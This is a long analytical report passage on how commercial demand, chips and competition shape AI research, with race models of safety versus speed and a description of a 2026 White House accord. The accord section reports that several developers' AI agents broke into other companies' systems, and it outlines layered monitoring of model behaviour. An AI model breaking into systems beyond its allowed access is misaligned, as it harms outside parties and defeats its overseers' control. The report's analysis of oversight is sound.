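Some improvements may also work only at a larger scale. If a better training method helps only in runs too large for a lab's current chips, discovering it sooner brings no benefit until the lab gets more.

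### Automated research as a business plan

Sales of coding agents ease the shortage of chips because labs can spend the revenue on more of them. Cunningham and colleagues include this reinvestment loop in a larger version of their model. They expect it to work more slowly than the research loop inside the lab, but the two add together, so a lab that sells its coding agent can reach self-sustaining progress with a weaker research loop than a lab that keeps the agent to itself.

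Anthropic makes this connection explicit to investors. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus, describes "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI, as the core of the company's business plan. He notes that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. On this reading, Claude Code sales matter to shareholders partly because they help pay for systems that would do Anthropic's research.

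OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that using AI to speed up research may advance its models faster than its ability to make them safe.

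## How commercial demand influences the choice of research

Customer spending affects which abilities an AI company trains, which benchmarks it competes on, which approaches get chips and staff, and what it publishes. Coding agents, for example, earn money and speed up their developer's own research, so AI companies have two reasons to work on them. Most other research offers neither benefit soon.

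### Anthropic's early choice of coding

Reasoning models learn from problems with checkable answers. When OpenAI introduced such models in late 2024, mathematics and programming contests were an obvious source. A contest problem is short, the solution starts from an empty file, and a program can check it in seconds. A programmer at work more often has to find a bug in a thousand files that other people wrote and fix it without breaking anything else.

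Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* explains that the company had "optimized somewhat less" for contest problems and concentrated on tasks closer to what businesses ask of language models. The announcement relied on the judgement of customers, including the software companies Cursor, Replit and Vercel, which had tried the model in their own products. It also introduced a limited preview of Claude Code, a tool Anthropic's engineers already relied on. Anthropic said it wanted to learn how programmers use Claude so that it could improve later models.

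According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has kept its focus on writing code and operating other software, while OpenAI has also tried to stay at the frontier in images and voice. On MirrorCode, a test of long programming tasks, OpenAI's leading model in November 2026 still did worse than a model Anthropic had offered in July.

Anthropic's revenue gives it little reason to shift its research away from programming. In the year to September, about 250 customers brought in at least $10 million each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The heaviest users inside the largest customers are nearly always software engineers, and Hindustan Times reports that they account for much of the spending on agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Research managers who ask which improvements would bring in the most money will therefore mostly hear about programming.

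Anthropic might have focused on coding even without customer demand, because programs can check code automatically and the company wants AI to do its research. Interconnects' *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress* also argues that people who follow AI closely, which includes researchers, notice progress more easily in coding than in other fields. Nobody outside the company can therefore say how much customers influenced the choice. The clearest sign of their influence is the move away from contest problems, which Anthropic explained by how businesses use its models. Demand does not determine every choice, however. Anthropic chose not to train Opus 5 on cybersecurity, although many companies would pay for a model with strong skills in it.

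### What OpenAI neglected

Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown* reports that OpenAI had reasoning models first, but that its researchers trained them to excel at problems from high-school programming competitions. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an interview with the people who built the Codex agent, the model o3 was already excellent at competitive programming but still needed extensive further training to match a project's style, write proper tests, describe its changes clearly and produce code that a team would accept.

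In early 2025 OpenAI gave its staff a new version of Codex, expecting an instant hit, but they used it less than executives had hoped. After the public launch that May, programmers went to Claude Code instead. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* quotes Brockman conceding in November 2026 that "we weren't really even in the conversation" on coding in the first half of the year. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), Altman told TIME that OpenAI had made mistakes in product direction and had fallen behind "specifically on pretraining in research".

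OpenAI was also following commercial demand when it was overtaken. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese account of the TIME article, reports that ChatGPT's explosive growth had led OpenAI to overlook programmers and businesses. Brockman said that its models had always led the coding benchmarks, but that the company had paid too little attention to details such as whether a model could pick up an interrupted task or work across many files. OpenAI was guided by its existing customers, who mostly wanted a chatbot, and by its researchers' own measure of progress, and neither reflected what professional programmers needed.

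Altman's enthusiasms also set the direction of OpenAI's work. DT Next's *High-wire act* describes a staff chat called "Making Sam's Tweets Reality", where employees worked out how to build the products he had announced on social media.

OpenAI changed its research as well as its sales pitch. It set up a team called coding ninja to make sure customers would find new models useful. In December 2025 it released GPT-5.2, which focused on coding and other professional work, although some employees wanted more time to improve the model. It closed Sora and began winding down its browser, moving resources to Codex. Simo, who ran its applications, told staff that Anthropic's revenue "is a proxy for how well they are accomplishing their mission". In 2019, Brockman had hoped that licensing would bring in money without affecting the research.

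The change worked commercially. At the start of 2026, Anthropic received three-quarters of the spending among some 120,000 companies that use both developers' tools. By September, according to an analysis by the model marketplace OpenRouter, the split was about even. Daily Sabah cites figures from the payments company Ramp that show a higher share for Anthropic, 60.1 percent of business spending on AI tokens in one week of October.

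The two leading developers' research programmes are more similar now than in early 2025. The Chinese companies trailing them may be adding to this convergence. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) suggests that these companies choose to work on areas where American models have already succeeded.

### Tests that resemble customers' work

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A training change that raises an important score is likely to go into the next model, so the choice of benchmark influences what researchers work on. Anthropic's 2025 announcement highlighted SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, and TAU-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated users and tools. Both benchmarks test work similar to what a company would buy.

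A benchmark that resembles real work can still measure it poorly. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after finding that at least 59.4 percent of the tasks it audited were flawed. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a particular implementation or checked for functions that the task never mentioned. Leading models had also seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. The article also notes that discrediting a contaminated test may help OpenAI against rivals who score well on it.

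OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and warned that flawed evaluations can distort research priorities. If no correct solution could pass the broken tasks, a perfect programmer would score about 70 percent. A laboratory that pursued the remaining 30 points would be teaching its model the quirks of the tests instead of something programmers needed.

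### Chips, staff and the hardware lottery

Demand also affects which approaches a developer can pursue. In April 2026 Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the Sora video models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models. Pursuing both branches was very hard because customer demand had left compute short. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's image generator, which people use heavily and which is built on the GPT design. Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting on text models. "Absolutely, yes," Brockman said, but he added that a laboratory has to choose and that he believes text models will lead to AGI.

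Chips also influence the choice of research, though more slowly. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced that term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the neural network, the kind of system behind every model in this field. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the general-purpose processors of the time had to fetch data through one narrow channel to memory. Training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which overloaded that channel. Progress had to wait for graphics chips, which were developed for video games and do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job with two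 processor cores and four graphics chips.

The cost of running a new method on existing chips, relative to the established method, is

relative cost = (operations needed, relative to the old method) ÷ (speed of those operations, relative to the old method)

If a new design needs a third as many operations, but today's chips perform them at a tenth of the speed, it takes about 3.3 times as long to run. A researcher who tries it will probably conclude that the idea is bad. Something like this happened to capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips normally used for neural networks.

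A chip designed for the new method could reverse the result, but in 2020 a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and paid off only if people used it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore optimise for older models with proven commercial uses. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI. Nearly all language models are transformers, which write one token after another, and manufacturers now tune chips to them. Text diffusion models, which start with noise and refine a whole passage at once, could lose out for lack of suitable hardware even if they would be better in the long run.

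More money is at stake now than when Hooker wrote. Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for chips and data centres that do today's calculations well, and an approach that ran badly on them would have to be far better to justify leaving them idle. By contrast, training on checkable answers spread within months because it used the same hardware as earlier methods.

Commercial demand also gave neural networks the hardware they needed. Graphics chips became cheap enough for researchers only because millions of people bought video games. The specialised machines of the 1980s and 1990s had no such market, and Thinking Machines, which made the best-known one, went bankrupt after its government funding dried up. Hooker also accepts that it's difficult to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so the hardware lottery explains how good ideas can fail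 but doesn't tell us how many have.

### Whether AI research has narrowed

Companies have reasons to pursue fewer ideas than would be best for everyone. Suppose one project has an 80 percent chance of adding $100 million to a laboratory's profits next year, and another has a 5 percent chance of producing, in ten years, a method worth $10 billion to the world. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the first is worth about $70 million today and the second about $124 million. But if competitors copy the new method and the laboratory keeps only a tenth of its value, the second project is worth about $12 million to the laboratory, so it will sensibly choose the first.

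In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used software to sort AI papers on the preprint site arXiv by topic, measured how varied the topics were, and compared papers that involved companies with the rest. They found that variety had stopped growing in the years before the study. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research, more influential, and more concentrated on deep learning (training large neural networks), which needs a lot of data and computing. It included less work on other methods, on social and ethical consequences, and on uses in fields such as health.

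Klinger and colleagues give three reasons for wanting variety in AI research. Alternatives to the dominant design are a fallback if it has a hidden fault, they may suit fields that it serves poorly, and new inventions often combine old ideas. For example, AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with much older methods of searching through moves.

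Their data end before ChatGPT. For a more recent picture, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the terms that papers use with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If p and q are the shares of each term in two papers, and m is the average of p and q, the distance is

√(½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m))

where KL is the same measure of difference that distillation uses. Papers that use the same terms in the same proportions are at distance zero. Between physics papers and between mathematics papers, the average distance has hardly changed since 2022. Computer science papers have become more alike as the field gathers around deep learning and generative AI. Commerce cannot take all the blame for that, since academics also move towards methods that work.

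Companies strongly influence who can do AI research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites findings that 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry and that companies produced all ten of the largest models of 2023. University researchers who want to study frontier models need a company's chips, model or permission.

### Publishing less

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of text used to train it. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the size, the data, the training method and the amount of compute, citing both competition and safety. Karpathy had worried about competition in 2018, fearing that open publication would help Google for free. Second Thoughts writes that papers describing advances have become quite rare at leading American laboratories, although Chinese developers still publish many of theirs. This is one informed writer's impression, since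 nobody has published a good count of what the laboratories hold back. The Chinese developers also often release their models' weights, which American academics use for research.

The laboratories still share some technical details. OpenAI has explained how its Codex harness works, and Kaplan disclosed how much compute most Claude models took to train. But a competitor can't learn from these disclosures how to train a better model.

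Secrecy seems to have delayed competitors by months rather than years in at least one important case. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model with a paper describing its own method. Methods that people can guess from the product don't stay secret for long. Failed experiments are easier to hide, and other laboratories may waste computing time repeating them.

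Secrecy also makes the narrowing of research harder to measure. Klinger and colleagues could study only what companies published. If a laboratory now works on ten unusual ideas and publishes none of them, its research will look narrower than it is.

### The claim that language models delayed AGI

In June 2024 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He blamed the company for ending the open publication of frontier research and for starting a boom in language models that drew attention and money away from everything else.

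The argument rests on a definition of intelligence that Chollet published in 2019. He distinguishes skill, which a system can gain with enough practice, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skills it was not prepared for. A language model that has read millions of programs may write good ones without being able to learn a new kind of task from a few examples. If that is right, larger models improve skill but do not address the harder problem of learning efficiently. Commercial success then slows work on that problem, because products that sell on skill attract people and chips that might have gone into solving it.

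Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, said in 2023 that large language models were "an off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. He thinks that an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions, and that text is a poor source for building that model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which LeCun estimates is about as much as the text used to train the largest language models. The child can learn to clear a table, but such chores are still hard for robots. LeCun advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models.

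The argument is strongest as a claim about opportunity cost. Even a very good product can delay AGI if the people and money behind it would otherwise have found a shorter route, so neither man had to show that language models were useless.

### What the ARC-AGI scores refute

Chollet built a test, ARC-AGI, based on his idea. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The solver is unlikely to have met the rule before, so memory should help little. The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

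| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness adapted for OpenAI's models | none | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified the score of 100 percent, the first perfect result on ARC-AGI-3. These results refute the prediction that systems descended from language models would fail at unfamiliar puzzles. Their scores rose from near zero to near 100 percent in 18 months on ARC-AGI-2 and in eight months on ARC-AGI-3.

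In 2024, Chollet was criticising models that answer straight from learned patterns, and he thought that adding a search for solutions would help. Reasoning models do something similar when they work through possibilities before answering. When an early version of o3 scored 75.7 percent on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, Chollet accepted that it could adapt to tasks it had never seen. He was right that larger text predictors were not enough by themselves, but wrong to think that the language-model boom was keeping the field from finding what they lacked, since OpenAI, the company he blamed, was first to release a model that had it.

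The scores are weaker evidence of general intelligence than their size suggests. Laboratories can practise on published puzzles of the same style, and they have a reason to because the test is famous, as was the case with coding benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra also lost almost 30 points without its special harness. The games do not require learning a job over several months, and they involve no physical objects, so they do not settle LeCun's argument about the physical world.

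Scores cannot show what other research would have achieved with the same money, but the arrival date of AGI could rule out Chollet's estimate of a five- to ten-year delay. ChatGPT started the boom in November 2022, and even without it AGI could not have arrived before then. If the delay is at least five years, AGI cannot arrive before November 2027, and if it is ten years, not before November 2032. Altman told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right by a definition that Chollet accepts, the delay was shorter than five years. If AGI takes until 2040, Chollet's estimate will still be possible but unproven. Dating the harm from GPT-3 in 2020 would move these limits about two years earlier.

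### Research without products

Some researchers have tried to avoid customers' influence by having no customers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left the company and in June 2024 started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with no other products before it. They argued that this would spare them management overhead and product cycles, and that safety, security and progress would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

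Investors gave Safe Superintelligence $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion by April 2025, when its valuation reached $32 billion. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would last about three months.

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that the gap in research compute is smaller than the totals suggest, because larger companies spend much of their compute on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. He also thinks that testing a new idea doesn't require the largest computers. The researchers who invented the transformer in 2017 used no more than a few dozen chips. Anthropic's accounts weaken the first point, since two-thirds of its compute spending goes to training, research and internal use. The evidence for the second point is stronger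 for discovering an idea than for proving that it works at full scale.

In the same interview Sutskever agreed with much of Chollet's complaint. He said the push for larger models had "sucked out all the air in the room", so that everyone was doing the same thing and there were more companies than ideas. But he had become less firm about having no product. He still saw an advantage in staying out of daily market competition, but said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because it might be valuable for people to see powerful AI out in the world.

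Newer companies have raised similar sums. LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which works on models of the physical world. In March 2026 it announced $1.03 billion in funding, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab (no relation to the bankrupt computer maker) in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion. That October the company began selling Tinker, a service customers use to adapt open-weight models.

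In these deals, investors buy shares in a company with little or no revenue, mostly because of its founders' reputations. This frees researchers from short-term customer demand, but they will need more money once their experiments grow, and by then investors will expect evidence. A product is the evidence investors understand best. Relying on a few famous people is also risky. Gross, then Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, left for Meta in mid-2025 after Meta reportedly tried to buy the company.

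According to Second Thoughts, if one of these companies finds a better approach, OpenAI and Anthropic are at least as likely to adopt it as the start-up is to use it to overtake them, since they already have the chips, staff and customers. The start-up would therefore have a strong reason to keep its discovery secret for as long as it could.

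## How early profits change a race between developers

A start-up with nothing to sell is rewarded only if its research succeeds, whereas a developer with products earns money at every stage and still hopes for the much larger reward that might go to the first company to build AGI. These early profits could make a developer more careful, because it has a business to lose, or less careful, because a rival that releases sooner can take its customers. Nobody has run such a race before, so much of the reasoning about it relies on simplified mathematical models.

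### A race with two rewards

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers that lasts W steps. In each step the developers share a market worth b, which represents sales of the products they make along the way. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together.

In each step a developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs c. Unsafe play skips the safety work, so it costs nothing and is s times as fast. An unsafe developer finishes in W/s steps, but it has a probability p of suffering a disaster that wipes out its earnings. There is also a probability d in each step that customers discover the shortcuts and refuse to buy that step's product. The average payoffs per step are:

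| Developer | Rival | Payoff per step |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/2W + b/2 − c |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1 − d) · b/(s + 1) + d · b − c |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p) · [sB/W + (1 − d) · sb/(s + 1)] |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p) · [sB/2W + (1 − d²) · b/2] |

The faster developer gets a larger share of the sales but the whole prize. If s, the unsafe developer's speed relative to its safe rival's, is 1.5 and customers don't notice the lack of safety, the unsafe developer gets 60 percent of the sales and its rival gets 40 percent.

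### When the prize dominates

Han and colleagues set b at 4, B at 10,000 and c at 1. In a short race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 a step, 25 times as much as the sales. With s at 1.5, d at 0.5 and a 60 percent risk of disaster, a developer earns:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Playing safe | 51 | 1.8 |
| Playing unsafe | 60.5 | 30.6 |

The developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a higher payoff when both play safe (51) than when both play unsafe (30.6), but each does better by playing unsafe, whatever the other does.

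The range of risks that produces this conflict is easy to work out if the small sales terms are ignored. Two safe developers earn B/2W each and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p) · sB/2W, so both prefer safety when

p > 1 − 1/s

To find out which behaviour would spread, Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns more. In such a population, safe play spreads if it earns more than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer wins a share of the prize only against another safe one, so the condition is B/2W > (1 − p) · (sB/W + sB/2W), or

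p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At s = 1.5, the two risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, all the developers do better by taking the risk. Between the thresholds, unsafe development spreads even though all the developers would be better off acting safely. Above 0.78, the danger is great enough that they act safely without any rules.

In the upper part of the conflict zone, the problem is trust. Once p passes 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67, a developer does worse by cheating on a safe rival than by staying safe, so an agreement to be safe would hold if both sides believed in it. Without that belief, each fears being the safe one that ends up with almost nothing. Han and colleagues included developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move, but this retaliation doesn't help in a short race because the rival's first shortcut already wins it the prize.

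### When sales dominate

In a race of a million steps the prize is worth only 0.01 a step, so developers compete for sales. If customers never notice shortcuts, two safe developers earn b/2 − c each and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p) · b/2. Speed has dropped out, because two equally fast developers split the same market however fast they go. Both prefer safety when

p > c/(b/2)

Safety is worthwhile if the risk of disaster is greater than the share of a developer's income that safety costs. That share is half with the numbers Han and colleagues use.

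Customers' reactions also matter much more in a long race. If customers catch half of the shortcuts, safe development spreads at any level of risk, because a safe developer picks up the sales that its rival loses. Retaliation works too, because many steps remain in which to punish a rival for taking shortcuts.

Han and colleagues conclude that in long races regulators may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking, because safe play can spread even when the risk of disaster is low enough for unsafe play to earn more. Two features of their model weaken this conclusion. It counts only the developers' earnings and leaves out the harm a disaster does to the public. Its payoffs also leave out the disaster risk to a developer that turns unsafe in retaliation. When customers don't notice unsafe play, adding that risk raises the level at which retaliators prevail from 0.25 to 0.5. Developers start to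 earn more by all playing safe at that same level, so retaliators no longer prevail where unsafe play would earn more.

Third, real safety work seems to cost far less than half of income. If safety took 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute throughout the first half of 2026, as it did in the one week the company measured, it cost roughly $360 million, or about 2 percent of revenue. This estimate leaves out salaries and the delay caused by testing. But at 2 percent, both developers would prefer safety for almost any serious level of risk.

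Real developers are somewhere between the two cases. Suppose the race has 100 steps and the same prize, but sales are worth 400 a step instead of 4. If customers notice no shortcuts, the conflict zone moves from risks of 33 to 78 percent to risks of 9 to 39 percent. If they catch half the shortcuts, safe play spreads at any risk. Larger early profits therefore make developers more careful in this model, especially if customers punish carelessness.

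In the model, however, developers keep their sales income, while real developers spend it on compute. If 60 percent of this year's sales income pays for a faster AI model next year, early sales start to have the same effect as the prize, and a developer has more reason to seek them quickly.

### More competitors

Adding competitors makes the conflict worse. With N developers, the upper threshold in the short race becomes

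1 − 1/(N · H · s)

where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. At s = 1.5 it rises from 0.78 for two developers to 0.88 for three and 0.94 for five, since a larger field is more likely to include someone who cuts corners and wins. The lower threshold stays at 0.33.

In the long race, extra competitors also split the sales. With b at 4 and c at 1, four safe developers would each earn 1 and spend all of it on safety.

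It also matters who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same race on networks. Unsafe play became much rarer when a few developers had many rivals and most had few, but little changed when every developer had four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, so the leading developers probably get little of this benefit.

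### Why three labs hurry in Gan's model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, whose model of compute shares appeared earlier, tries to measure how much a commercial prize speeds up a race. The model has three labs going from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. When the labs race, each chooses 50 percent and the transition takes 18 months. Under a common rule set to maximise their combined value, it takes 69 months.

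A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys them all. If they survive, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two rivals who arrive together has a 55 percent chance, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

A month's delay gives safety research more time, which reduces the total danger. Gan calculates how large that reduction must be for a lab to accept the delay, and calls this amount a hurdle. Two things raise the hurdle. First, waiting lowers the lab's odds of winning the prize, which reduces the lab's value by 2.5 percent for a month's wait, on top of the 0.25 percent it loses through delay alone. Second, each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, since the other two labs bear the rest, so the reduction has to be three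 times as large for the lab to accept the delay.

| Forces at work | Hurdle, percent a month | Compute for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and shared danger | 3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25 | 50% | 75% |
| Shared danger only | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Prize only | 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and the share due to the prize depends on whether the prize or the shared danger is removed first. Removing the prize first cuts the chance from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap. Removing the shared danger first cuts it to 33 percent, and removing the prize then closes the last 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The shares differ because the two forces multiply each other. Gan averages them to get 65 percent, which is a reasonable convention,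 though neither order is the true one.

The result depends even more on the inputs. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan assumes that labs put half of their compute into research and that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value. He then sets the prize's sensitivity to speed so that labs in the model choose to put exactly half of their compute into research. The prize therefore accounts for whatever the other forces don't explain, and the model cannot be used to test whether real labs care about it that much. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the prize's share falls to 69 or 20 percent, depending on the order, with an average of 44. If the stage takes less than about 13 months, no sensitivity to speed makes the labs choose 50 percent. Gan cites forecasts with medians of 9 to 18 months,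 so the model cannot match the assumed research share for part of the plausible range.

The 69-month stage is also close to a halt, because a lab using 0.06 percent of its compute would start at about a thirtieth of full speed and then rely on growth in its computing power. If a common rule could delay the stage by at most 12 months, the stage would take 30 months and carry a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

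Gan's model leaves out early profits, because income from customers does not count towards a lab's payoff. With four or five labs, each puts 95 percent of its compute into research and 5 percent into safety, leaving none for customers. A company with billions of dollars in sales would not do that. The model therefore omits the compute that serving customers takes away from research, although, like Gan's earlier model, it also omits the chips that customers' money would buy.

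One of Gan's variations better shows how an established business might affect the race. The main case assumes that the prize is worth three times the business each lab keeps. When the two are worth the same and nothing else changes, racing labs put 8 percent of their compute into research and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. So products that give every developer a secure business would slow the race, and products that help one developer capture the whole market would speed it up.

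### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord asks developers to make sure that their models do not break into other companies' systems, as several developers' agents had done earlier that year.

Kumari's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and in use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports. The accord does not establish a common auditor or a standard way of testing.

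The accord is voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

Gan expects the accord to leave the speed of the race unchanged, because each lab can still choose its own research share. Even if audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the racing labs in the model would put the other 75 percent into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. If a single lab slowed to the common-rule pace, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent,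 and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57 percent.

Audits do better in the model by Han and colleagues, but only when sales matter. A developer caught taking shortcuts loses its sales but can still win the prize. In the short race, raising the chance of detection from zero to certainty lowers the upper threshold only from 0.78 to 0.76. In the long race, catching half of the shortcuts is enough to make safe play spread. This works only if customers learn the audit results, which the accord does not require companies to publish.

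### Code reds, price cuts and release dates

Google's response to ChatGPT shows that an established business can make a developer both more cautious and more hurried. Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but had not opened it to the general public. Soon afterwards, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company had more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. Google's managers nonetheless declared a "code red", and in January 2023 the New York Times reported a plan to "recalibrate" the risk the company would accept when releasing AI.

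Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Bard made a factual error in an advertisement, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had "made them dance". The threat to Google's search profits gave it a reason to release a chatbot quickly, though those same profits had earlier been a reason to wait.

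Three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI and Google had reversed positions, as Vesti.bg's *Защо Google предизвика "код червено" в OpenAI* notes. Jacobs (2025), in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, describes a memo obtained by The Wall Street Journal in which Altman declared a "code red", OpenAI's highest level of urgency. Google's latest Gemini model had beaten OpenAI's on several benchmarks, and Gemini's monthly users had risen from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. OpenAI postponed advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. It moved staff to ChatGPT and held daily calls about improving it.

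In the memo, Altman asked for a faster, more reliable and more personal ChatGPT that could answer a wider range of questions. These goals suit a company competing for users, and OpenAI gave up some immediate advertising income to pursue them. Altman also promised to release a new reasoning model the following week. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month against the wishes of some employees, which is evidence of haste, but employees who ask for more time to improve a model are not necessarily warning that it is dangerous.

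Developers now release models much more often. OpenAI took about 33 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and another 29 to reach GPT-5, but released GPT-5.2 four months later. Anthropic took 14 months to go from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, but only about two to go from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Shorter intervals are weak evidence of carelessness, because developers can now improve a model through post-training without repeating the long pretraining run, and agents do much of the engineering.

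Testing time is better evidence. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to check its latest models, down from several months. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient and automated testing. That month it also revised its safety framework to allow changes to its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions included a public announcement and a check that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Even so, the policy resembles the retaliating strategy in the model by Han and colleagues, in which a developer plays safe until its rival stops.

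Price cuts are harder to interpret. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 percent in June 2025, less than two months after releasing it, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds that November. In the race model, a price war shrinks b and leaves less to spend on safety. But inference has also become much cheaper to provide. Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 were still far above the cost of serving its customers, so competition had not yet left it too poor to pay for safety.

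### When an early lead lasts

The value of winning the race depends on whether the winner can keep its lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Sytsma (2026) at the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following economy after AGI. The leader begins with better technology, wider use of it and more hardware. These advantages tend to fade as the follower catches up, but three feedback loops can widen them. Better AI can speed up AI research. Wider use can teach the leader how to improve its technology, which encourages still wider use. Higher income can pay for more hardware.

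For the loop between use and learning, the lead grows if

β · ρ > λ₁ · λ₂

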